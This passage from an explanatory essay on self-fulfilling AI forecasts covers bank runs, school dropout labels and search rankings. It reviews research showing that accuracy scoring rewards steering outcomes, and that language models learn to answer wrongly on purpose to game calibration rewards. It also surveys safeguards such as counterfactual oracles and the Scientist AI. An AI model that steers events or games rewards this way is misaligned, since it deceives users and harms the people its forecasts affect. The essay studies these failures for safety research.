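Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* to study an automated system that estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools see the score and a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state advises them to help high-risk students first. A good high-risk warning should lead to help that enables the student to graduate on time, contrary to the prediction.

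The labels sorted students well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. To measure the labels' influence, Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores were within about 0.01 of the line between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2 to 11.6).

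The study therefore could not rule out that the label had no effect, or that it had a benefit as large as 4.8 points, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But it is good evidence that the label was not causing the dropouts it predicted, at least for students near the cutoff. If the help worked, the system's record understates how well it identified students at risk.

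The system made one large error that its influence cannot explain. Its scores were consistently too low, and White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Warnings that helped students graduate would also make the scores too low, but a label with an effect of about five points could hardly produce an error of 45 points.

The threshold method assumes that nothing else affecting graduation changes abruptly at the same score. It also measures only the label's effect on students near the threshold. If counsellors look at the scores themselves, they may treat students just above and just below the threshold alike. The comparison would then show no effect, even if the system as a whole helped many students.

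Schools may also have lacked the money or guidance to turn a warning into useful help. Finding at-risk students was not the main difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues built a model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the students it ranked in the riskiest 11%, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about each student.

### Synthetic controls and changes of scale

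Where there is no threshold, researchers can compare the judged case with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of unjudged cases. Another Community Notes study used this method to measure reposts. Researchers have to assume that the judged case and its control would have continued to follow the same course without the verdict. That assumption is doubtful when the publisher acts on information that outsiders lack, as a rating agency may when it downgrades a firm.

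A change of scale, such as Moody's recalibration of its municipal ratings in 2010, avoids this problem. Researchers still have to assume that readers learn nothing new about the borrowers from the new scale, and that nothing else affects regraded borrowers differently from the rest at the same time. If readers can work out the new grades in advance, some of the reaction will come before the official date, and a comparison around that date will miss it. The method also measures the effect of replacing one verdict with another, which may differ from the effect of publishing a first verdict.

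### Learning from past predictions

A developer with years of records might hope to avoid experiments. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied the obvious approach of training a second model to predict each outcome from both the facts of the case and the published forecast. In principle, the developer could then use this model to estimate what would have happened after a different forecast.

Most systems always give the same forecast for the same facts, which makes it hard to separate their influence from their accuracy. Suppose a system scores firms' debts from 0 to 100 and publishes the score as the percentage chance of failure, and that firms fail at exactly the published rates. Debt might cause all the failures, with the forecasts having no effect, or the failure rate might be half the debt score plus half the forecast. Both explanations fit every record, but if the system published 10%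 for a firm with a score of 40, the firm's chance of failure would be 40% under the first explanation and 25% under the second.

More data of the same kind would not help. Adding the forecasts to the second model can even make it less accurate. In one simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a model given the forecasts attributed the whole outcome to them, and it made larger errors under a new system than a model trained without them.

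They proved that the effect can be recovered in three situations:

- **The forecasts include some randomness.** If the system published 35% for some firms with a score of 40 and 45% for others, failure rates would be equal if forecasts did nothing, and 37.5% and 42.5% if they supplied half the effect. Small random changes are less disruptive than large ones, but they produce small differences, which take many cases to detect.
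- **The forecasting formula is more complex than the true relationship.** If failures really rise in a straight line with debt but the forecasts follow a curve, any matching curve in the failures must come from the forecasts.
- **The forecasts come in a few distinct grades.** Outcomes may then jump where the grade changes, as in the threshold method. To apply the result away from the jump, the developer has to assume that the grade has the same effect on every kind of case.

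Relying on a complex formula seems the riskiest of these methods. Developers usually add a curve to a forecasting formula because past outcomes followed one, so a curve in later outcomes may reflect the real relationship rather than the forecast's influence.

The method worked well in simulations that combined real census data with invented reactions, provided one of the conditions held. This confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real systems meet the conditions. Perdomo and colleagues also tried the method in Wisconsin, and again could not rule out that the predictions had no effect.

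Separating a system's influence from its accuracy requires a record of what the system published at the time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets seldom include one. Developers who overwrite old forecasts lose the chance to do this analysis later.

### Performative power

The methods so far estimate the effect of a particular verdict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm could change people's behaviour if it chose to. For each action f that the firm could take, such as changing its algorithm, let z(u) be what person u does now and z_f(u) what they would do after the change. Performative power is then

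P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

The average covers everyone in the chosen population. Because it uses distances, opposite changes do not cancel out. In the invented town, a poll left candidate A on 52% but changed what 370 of 12,500 voters did. If each changed voter counts as a distance of one, the newspaper's performative power would be at least 2.96%. It might be higher, because a different poll could have affected more voters. Measuring the effect of any one action therefore gives a minimum for P.

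Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power can gain almost nothing by steering people, so it can do little better than learn from existing data. Low power is therefore a reason to credit a good record to accurate prediction rather than influence. In their model, two competing firms with identical services have no power, because users can switch. Competition may not limit the influence of AI verdicts in the same way. If two newspapers publish the same system's forecast that a bank will fail, they could together start a run even if neither has much influence alone.

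Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search, where an automated ranking is in effect a public judgment of which pages are most relevant. For *An engine not a camera*, they recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, and recorded 56,971 clicks over five months. When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down one place and adding advertisements and shopping boxes cut its clicks by 66%, though this figure comes from the small share of searches where Google showed such boxes.

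Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. An engineer who judged each ranking by its own clicks would have concluded that every ranking put the right result on top. The experiment could also detect accuracy, because Google's first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. Clicking a link is much easier than withdrawing savings or changing a vote, so a large effect on clicks does not imply an equally large one on banks or elections.

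To estimate a firm's wider power from clicks, the researchers also accounted for visitors who arrive by other routes. In their example, a shopping site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the results page removed about 53% of these top-two clicks, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). Similarly, an AI system that strongly influences its users may have little effect on an event if few of the people who can affect the event use the system.

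### When a verdict affects other subjects

All these estimates can be wrong if a verdict about one subject affects another. In the experiment with 2,000 firms, 25% of the firms failed overall. Suppose that 25% would also have failed if the newspaper had published nothing, and that customers moved from the firms with published forecasts to their rivals. Publication would then have changed which firms failed without changing the total, but the two groups' failure rates would still differ by ten points.

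Spillovers can also hide harm. If only 10% of the firms would have failed without any publication, and panic spread from the named firms to the others, then publication raised the failure rate to 20% among firms whose forecasts stayed secret and to 30% among the named firms. The experiment would again show a gap of ten points between the two groups.

In Wisconsin, a counsellor with limited time might help a student just inside the high-risk group instead of one just outside it. Part of the estimated 4.8 points would then come from the second student's loss. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out more generally that changing one person's prediction may have a different effect from changing the system for everyone.

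The newspaper could reduce the problem by randomising whole regions, if customers and panic rarely spread from one region to another. But firms in the same region tend to do well or badly together, so they provide less independent evidence. With 20 regions of 100 firms each, even a correlation of 0.02 between firms in a region would widen the margin of error from about four points to between six and seven. For a national election, there may be no separate regions to compare.

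### Withholding a useful warning

Withholding verdicts at random is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether publication helps. If there were no spillovers in the invented experiment, publication caused about 100 failures, and the firms whose forecasts stayed secret were better off. But when a verdict is a warning that probably helps, an experiment deliberately denies it to some of the people who need it.

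Wisconsin labels about 7,000 students in each grade as high-risk. Suppose the state withheld the label from 2,000 of them and gave it to another 2,000. If the label raises the graduation rate by 4.8 points, about 96 students in the first group would fail to graduate on time as a result, but the state would know the effect to within about three points. Without such a trial, it may spend money for years on a warning that does nothing, when other help might have kept more students in school.

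The label may also harm students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil who thought her schools had probably seen her as high-risk. She said the system gives such children no chance because "you're already labeling them". If she is right, students without the label might be better off.

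This argument would not justify withholding a warning that doctors already know saves lives. Some publishers also cannot randomise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that random credit predictions would mean random interest rates, which lending rules make difficult.

A school system could limit the harm by randomising the label only for students near the threshold, where it is least clear who needs help. The result would apply only to those students, as in the threshold study. But randomising would let the school system include a wider range of scores than that study, and so more students, without assuming that graduation rates change smoothly with the score.

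## Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A published forecast can change events, but whether a forecaster gains by changing them depends on the scoring. Developers usually score forecasts for accuracy. The standard scores work well for events that forecasts don't affect, such as the weather.

### Why honesty normally pays

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One example is squared error, where lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

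Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the report is from the forecaster's belief. If q is 30%, the expected error is 0.21 for a report of 30%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 0%. No report can remove the 0.21, so the forecaster does best by reporting 30%.

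This argument assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, as a 1956 paper quoted by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, stated openly. If publication changes the probability to g(p), the expected error becomes

g(1 − g) + (p − g)²

where g is short for g(p). The uncertainty term is 0.25 when the event is a coin toss and zero when it is certain either way. A forecaster can now lower its error by making the event more certain, as well as by describing it correctly.

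### Scoring the bank-run forecasts

The newspaper's bank had three correct forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the expected squared error for these and some others.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
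| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same error, so a reward for accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one under which the bank will probably survive. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error. That forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but it makes the outcome more predictable. Across 100 such banks, announcing 100% would lead to about 95 runs, compared with ten if the system honestly announced 10%, but its error would be 40% lower.

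Squared error gives equally predictable outcomes the same score, whether they are good or bad. If depositors were slightly easier to reassure than to frighten, so that the curve was reversed, the best-scoring forecast would be 0% and the chance of a run would be 5.4%.

The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, has the same problem as squared error. Its penalty for a wrong forecast of 100% is infinite. The best forecast for this bank under that score is about 97%, and announcing that forecast makes a run about 94% likely.

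### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report scores best when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues, who count only fixed points as honest forecasts, proved that for every such rule there are reactions for which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point. This can happen even when there is only one fixed point and people react mildly.

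They also proved that such cases are typical. For a randomly chosen smooth reaction function, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is a fixed point is zero.

If the newspaper prints 9% instead of the honest 10% forecast for the bank, the chance of a run falls to 9.6%. The uncertainty term falls by about 0.0031, while the inaccuracy term rises by only 0.00004. A small lie adds almost nothing to the inaccuracy term because that term depends on the square of the gap between the printed forecast and the resulting chance. The gain from steering is much larger, unless small changes in the forecast don't affect the event's chance at that point or that chance is 50%.

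Under squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for a yes/no event limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the event's resulting chance. The gap can be no more than the forecast's distance from 50% times the steepest slope of g, the function that gives the event's chance for each published forecast. Suppose an event has a baseline of 60%, and each point by which the published forecast exceeds 60% adds 0.4 points to its chance. The best-scoring forecast is 80%, which raises the chance to 68%. That forecast is wrong by 12 points, the limit (0.4 × 30), yet its expected error is 0.232, compared with 0.240 for an honest 60%. If each point added 0.45 points instead, the best-scoring forecast would be 100%.

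For yes/no events, a designer who knows the steepest possible slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the inaccuracy as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast probability. To keep errors under one percentage point when the slope may be as high as one, the rule has to penalize a small mistake near 67% more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. This is a serious practical drawback, because a system trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with such a guarantee must have similarly lopsided penalties.

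Even this rule would favor some honest forecasts over others. It gives better scores to higher probabilities, so a designer who scored forecasts of a run would reward 90% over 10%. Scoring forecasts of the bank's survival instead would favor the forecast with a 10% chance of a run. A designer who noticed this could word the question to protect the bank, but one who didn't might unknowingly decide whether the bank survives by how they worded it.

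With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily accurate for every reaction of a given strength. For example, a forecast about candidates A, B and C can be wrong about how B and C will divide their votes while pushing the result towards A. The forecaster can then accept a small penalty for the error in return for a gain from the push. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, out of a possible 1.41 or so.

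### Scores that do not reward certainty

Since the trouble comes from the uncertainty term, one solution is to subtract it. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. For n cases that all received forecast p, and in which the event happened in a share s, the estimate is

(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second part corrects for chance differences between s and the underlying probability. If 95 of 100 banks have runs after a forecast of 100%, the estimated penalty is about 0.0020. If 10 of 100 have runs after a forecast of 10%, it is about −0.0009, so the honest forecast now scores better. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each forecast, so it can't be used for a single national election. It also scores all three honest bank forecasts equally on average, which removes the reward for steering but adds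 no reason to keep the bank open.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests paying experts the same amount whatever happens, minus a penalty if an audit finds a misreport. Audits are more likely to catch larger misreports. Since experts can change only their expected penalty, they do best by reporting honestly.

Adding audits to an ordinary proper score is less effective. In the example with a 60% baseline, suppose the expected audit penalty is 0.8 times the squared distance between the forecast and 60%. The best forecast then falls from 80% to 64%. Heavier penalties would bring it closer, but Chan proved that no finite penalty would bring it to exactly 60%.

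Chan treats the baseline as the honest report, which causes a problem with self-defeating forecasts. In one of the paper's models, voters stay home because their candidate looks certain to win. If the baseline is 90%, publishing 90% lowers the candidate's chance of winning to about 64%. The audit would then reward a forecast that was off by about 26 points because it was published. An auditor could compare the forecast with g(p) instead, but would need to know how people react.

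Audits also require someone to judge what the forecaster should have said. Investigators may be able to do this for a financial institution by demanding its documents, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. Developers could deduct points during training, but they would still need an independent estimate of the probability in at least some cases.

### Which systems would learn to steer

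Whether a real AI system would learn to print 100% for the bank depends on how it is trained. If developers fit it to a fixed set of past records, its predictions can't change the outcomes, so it can score better only by matching the records more closely. As long as the answers are already settled, this is true even of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries various responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

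Repeated retraining treats outcomes as given within each round, although it changes them between rounds, so it moves the bank's forecast towards 10% or 90% rather than 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods that adjust a forecast slightly after each outcome also tend towards fixed points. Each adjustment moves the forecast towards the latest outcome, and the upward and downward moves balance only when the forecast equals the event's probability.

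*No-regret learning* leads to honest forecasts for a similar reason. Oesterheld and colleagues define regret as how much worse the system scores than a rival who knows the probability each event has once the system's forecast is public. The rival's own forecasts don't affect events. If the newspaper prints 100%, the rival reports 94.6% and scores slightly better on average, so total regret keeps growing. The rival can't beat a printed forecast of 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, average regret approaches zero in the long run if and only if the average gap between forecasts and probabilities does too. If the rival's forecasts also changed events, low regret would instead require the best-scoring forecast.

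None of these methods searches for the better of two honest forecasts, but steering becomes likely when a method compares forecasts by how accurate they are after publication. If a reinforcement-learning system published different forecasts for many similar banks, its 100% forecasts would have an average error of about 0.054 and its 10% forecasts an average error of about 0.09. It would learn to publish 100% even if it had no plan to cause runs and no understanding of why they happened.

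Selection among systems can have the same effect, even if each system learns in a way that ignores its influence. In the first test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second makes the first perfectly predictable in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way predicted close to zero and so did not make the next round's first number predictable.

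The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to give the bad prediction now to get an easier task later. The scoring rule had not changed, but copies that happened to make their later tasks easier had better records when the worst were replaced, so they survived.

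The same behavior also appeared without selection among copies over several rounds. In a second test, programs had to choose between a larger reward now and a better position in the next round, and their designers wanted them to consider only the present. Programs trained with Q-learning, a standard method, kept giving up the present reward in three of five runs. A program that had just given up its reward was likely to do so again, so it tended to make this choice when it was already in a good position. Q-learning then wrongly attributed some of the benefit of that position to the choice.

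Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted which articles people would click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations change readers, so it can't show how strongly they do in reality, but it does show that changing the training method can increase the shift in readers even when the measure of success stays the same. The extra shift appeared only among programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker programs could not make use of their influence on readers.

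The researchers tried to remove this advantage by rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that when one program made the future easier, another usually benefited. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A publisher might create the same pressure by accident. If a newspaper assigned several AI forecasters to different groups of banks and each year kept the one with the lowest error, it would favour any forecaster that made its own banks more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition as one route to steering. Another is for a model to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.

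Hudson also warns that a model trained only on historical data may recognise, once people start using it, that its forecasts can now affect events. The training data can't show whether it will then report its beliefs or seek the best score, because both led to the same forecasts when the outcomes were fixed.

Hudson's experiment tested what happens when training directly rewards influence. Small models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose one based on those predictions. The models became better at predicting the result of whichever action the user took, because they pushed the user towards predictable ones. Their predictions across all eight actions became worse, and the user's benefit levelled off earlier and lower than with models trained without that incentive.

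### A related test on language models

The closest test on current language models is *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer a question and state how likely the answer is to be right. The models earn a point for a correct answer and are penalized for miscalibrated confidence. If the penalty is too heavy, a model can get more reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it.

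Suppose the penalty is twice the squared error, and a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. If it gives its best answer and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12. It does better by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting nearly zero confidence, which earns a reward of about zero. If the penalty is only the squared error, the best answer earns 0.09, so a deliberately wrong answer is no longer better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this lighter penalty and shows that, among calibrated responses, the model earns the most from the answer most likely to be right.

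In experiments with mathematics problems and questions about texts, Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose when doing so earns a higher reward. Rewards designed to prevent this behavior discouraged it. This is direct evidence that training can teach language models to make an outcome worse so that it is easier to predict.

A model has complete control over whether it gives a wrong answer. To gain by predicting bank runs, it would also have to know how depositors react to its forecasts. It could learn this from the results of many published forecasts, or it might already know enough from reading about past runs.

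## AI designs that account for their own influence

Scoring a system on the accuracy of its published forecasts can train it to steer events. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that incentive and still get useful forecasts. One is to have the system forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer. Another is to train it to predict the effect of each possible answer, and let separate software that people can audit choose which one to give. A more recent proposal replaces the single figure with a range set by a fixed rule.

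### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is a system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

Suppose a newspaper uses an AI system to forecast bank failures. After the system gives its forecast, a random draw decides whether the forecast is published or scored. In 49 cases out of 50, the system shuts down with no score and the newspaper prints the forecast. In the other case, nobody ever sees the forecast. An automated program waits to see whether the bank fails, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

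The system has to answer before a draw decides whether its forecast is published or hidden. Only a hidden forecast can earn a reward, so the system does best to answer as if nobody will read its forecast. A hidden forecast can't affect the bank, so the scoring rule works as well as it does for weather forecasts, and the best-scoring answer is the baseline, which is the forecast of what happens to the bank when no forecast is published.

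Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from their control. Even then, being released would not raise its score, because only answers that nobody reads are scored. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, reach the same conclusion by diagramming causes and effects. In an ordinary system, a path leads from the printed answer through its effects on the world to the score, but a counterfactual oracle has no such path. This protection fails if the system can tamper with the automated scorer.

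To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast stayed hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When it was public, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, publishing a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. A public forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

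Such errors matter less when the forecast is a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false once someone acts on them. In the student example, counsellors help anyone with a forecast below 80%, which raises the chance of graduating from 70% to 85%. A counterfactual oracle would publish 70%, which is the correct chance without the warning but 15 points too low once the counsellors help.

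Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle's answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody reads the answer and every reader knows that assumption is false. In the navigation example, the oracle would announce the usual 20% chance of a jam on the bridge. The announcement would raise the chance to 70%, so a driver who relied on it would probably end up in the jam.

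One possible reply to Heitzig's objection is that the question a forecast should answer depends on what its reader can do. A counsellor who can change the outcome needs to know what will happen if nobody steps in, while a driver, who can't clear the bridge, needs to know how busy it will be after everyone has seen the forecast. The objection therefore seems strong for forecasts that large crowds act on, but weak for warnings to someone who can help. A bank forecast has both kinds of reader, since a depositor is in the driver's position and a regulator is closer to the counsellor's.

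The design also depends on what people do when the answer is hidden. If the question is whether a treatment will work, someone has to try it even in the hidden cases, or the scorer will have nothing to check. People must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. Two newspapers could cause this problem by accident. If each independently hid one forecast in 100, both forecasts for a bank would be hidden in only one case in 10,000. Each system would learn almost entirely from banks whose depositors had read the rival's forecast.

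*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the idea to general predictive models. It suggests asking for a forecast of a world in which people have committed in advance not to look at the model's output, depending on a random number. It concludes that this imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems, to keep other systems' predictions from causing trouble. That may be safer, but such a forecast would be of limited use in a market where many traders already rely on AI.

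### Separating prediction from publication

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scientist AI, a design that researchers at LawZero are developing. One part, the predictor, estimates probabilities, and another, the scaffold, decides what to publish.

Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining initial assumptions with those records. Developers may not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of the real or expected consequences of publishing its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. It rules out keeping whichever version was most accurate after publication, the kind of selection that led to steering in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. If a bank fails after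 a published forecast, developers may add the failure to the records for a later version, but only as another fact to explain.

The formal definition requires the training to be symmetric. If two futures are interchangeable given the initial assumptions and everything that has already happened, swapping them must make no difference to the training. In one of the paper's examples, a point repeatedly moves one step left or right, and any published probability of a step to the right becomes the actual probability if it is between 25% and 75%. A predictor with this symmetry can't pull the point towards a position ten steps to the right without pulling it equally towards the position ten steps to the left. It can still pull the point towards the middle, as the paper acknowledges. The symmetry probably protects a bank less, because a run and the absence of a run are rarely interchangeable.

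The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of publication. Suppose a newspaper with a good record prints a 90% chance that a bank will fail. An outsider would take this as evidence that the bank's accounts are bad. The predictor has to treat its own published answer as an *intervention*, as if someone had simply set the figure to 90%. The figure is then no evidence about the accounts, but it may still change what depositors do. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts the training question in everyday terms: how likely would the event be if the system gave this answer, even though it may in fact give a different one?

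The reaction function, g, gives the answer to that question for every possible forecast. The predictor never has to choose between correct forecasts, because g(0.10), g(0.60) and g(0.90) each have a single value. The scaffold makes that choice using explicit criteria that people have audited. It could acceptably choose the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. For the bank with correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, a scaffold using this criterion to avoid runs would publish 10%. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error. For the student, that forecast is just under 80%. Publishing it leads to the student getting help, and the forecast turns out to be about five points too low.

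The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast and a 10% chance if it prints a forecast of 10%. Publication raises the log-odds by about 0.75, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the forecast, even though it is correct. If the chance without a forecast were 50%, the scaffold would publish the same forecast, because publication would make a run less likely. The comparison assumes that publishing nothing is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that the limit needs separate analysis where publishing nothing is also risky.

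They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has the symmetry that consequence-invariance requires. Their main theorem covers the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, with the withholding rule in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

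Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short once one assumes a finite C exists. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. The paper argues, but does not prove, that both are small, reasoning that a harm such as escaping human oversight takes many coordinated errors, which untrained predictors rarely make and training does not reward. The wider safety case also assumes that many individually acceptable forecasts will not add up to an unacceptable risk.

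This is a reasonable argument about harms that require coordination, but one wrong forecast in the newspaper might be enough to start a bank run, and the paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It also excludes deliberate misuse and leaves groups of interacting predictors to future work, so it doesn't cover several newspapers that each publish a forecast for the same bank.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. It needs software that separates established facts from things people have said, so that it records the post "this bank is insolvent" as a claim by a particular person on a particular date. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software must do but give no finished algorithm, and they leave tests of several key assumptions to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the project as under way, with much still to do.

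### Publishing a range

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a system with several consistent answers could pick the one that commits least about the future. Heitzig turns a similar idea into an exact rule. He accepts that forecasts influence events, since people consult forecasters in order to act on what they learn, but he warns that a system able to choose between several correct answers might learn to choose for its own ends. He therefore proposes that the system publish a set of probabilities, under a rule that leaves it no choice.

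The simplest test for such a set is whether the event's probability after publication falls inside it. But the range from 0% to 100% always passes. For the bank, 10% alone and 90% alone also pass, so the test does not settle the original choice.

Heitzig's stronger test allows for readers who narrow the set. A depositor who sees "10% to 50%" may act as if the newspaper had printed 50%, or 10% to 20%. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result when readers act on any part of it. One such part is the empty set, which represents no forecast, so a strongly self-consistent set always contains the baseline. If the forecast has to be an unbroken range, it must be the smallest range that contains all the probabilities that could result.

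Tarski's theorem, which Manso used for credit ratings, guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists, even when reactions change abruptly. The system publishes that set. If counsellors respond to any range either by helping or by not helping, the student's range would run from 70%, the chance of graduating without help, to 85%, the chance with help.

The range is easy to find if two conditions hold. First, g is continuous, and a higher forecast never makes the event less likely. Second, the reaction to a range lies within the span of reactions to the single figures in it. Heitzig proves that the range then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach starting from the baseline.

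The bank with three correct forecasts meets the first condition for any forecast above about 0.7%, which is enough here. From a baseline of 50%, repeated correction lowers the forecast to 10%, so the newspaper would print a range of 10% to 50%. From 70%, it raises the forecast to 90%, so the newspaper would print 70% to 90%.

The range changes abruptly when the baseline crosses 60%.

| Baseline | Published range | Chance of a run if readers act on the midpoint |
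|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% | 29% |
| 60% | 60% only | 60% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% to 90% | 82% |

A two-point error in estimating the baseline could therefore raise the chance of a run from 29% to 78%. Publishing the baseline itself would be much less risky, because a forecast of 59% leads to a 58.8% chance of a run and a forecast of 61% leads to 61.2%. Repeated corrections would slowly move those two forecasts apart, but the range shows readers the end result immediately.

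Heitzig rejects extending the range to the nearest stable fixed point because the resulting range may not be self-consistent. With a baseline of 55%, the nearest such point is 90%, but a reader who saw "55% to 90%" and acted on 55% would bring about a 53.8% chance, which is outside the range. Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version of the rule, which includes the baseline and every correct single forecast. For this bank, it gives 10% to 90% for any baseline between those figures. This removes the jump, but a depositor could do little with that range.

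Readers might also mistake the range for an ordinary margin of error, but a system with complete data on the bank and its depositors would still publish 10% to 50%. The range could help a regulator see how much the outcome depends on the depositors. It seems less helpful to the depositors, who have to decide whether to withdraw their money.

The range from Heitzig's rule can be wide even when only one forecast is correct. Suppose the chance of a jam on the bridge is 80% minus half the published forecast, so that a forecast of 20% leads to a 70% chance, as before. Only a forecast of about 53% would match the resulting chance. If the baseline is 20% and drivers act on the midpoint of a range, Heitzig's rule gives a range of 20% to 70%, though a driver would surely prefer the single figure of 53%.

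The second condition could easily fail too, because uncertainty can upset people. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and a wide range unsettles her enough to change the outcome. If the answer can have gaps, it becomes a block from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%. Depositors might react similarly if a newspaper printed "10% to 50%" for a bank they had thought safe.

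### What each design leaves to people

The next table applies all three designs to the same bank. It assumes that the Scientist AI's scaffold picks the correct forecast with the lowest chance of a run, and that readers act on the midpoint of a range.

| Design | Printed if the baseline is 50% | Chance of a run | Printed if the baseline is 70% | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 50% | 47.6% | 70% | 71.8% |
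| Scientist AI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Heitzig's range | 10% to 50% | 24.6% | 70% to 90% | 82.1% |

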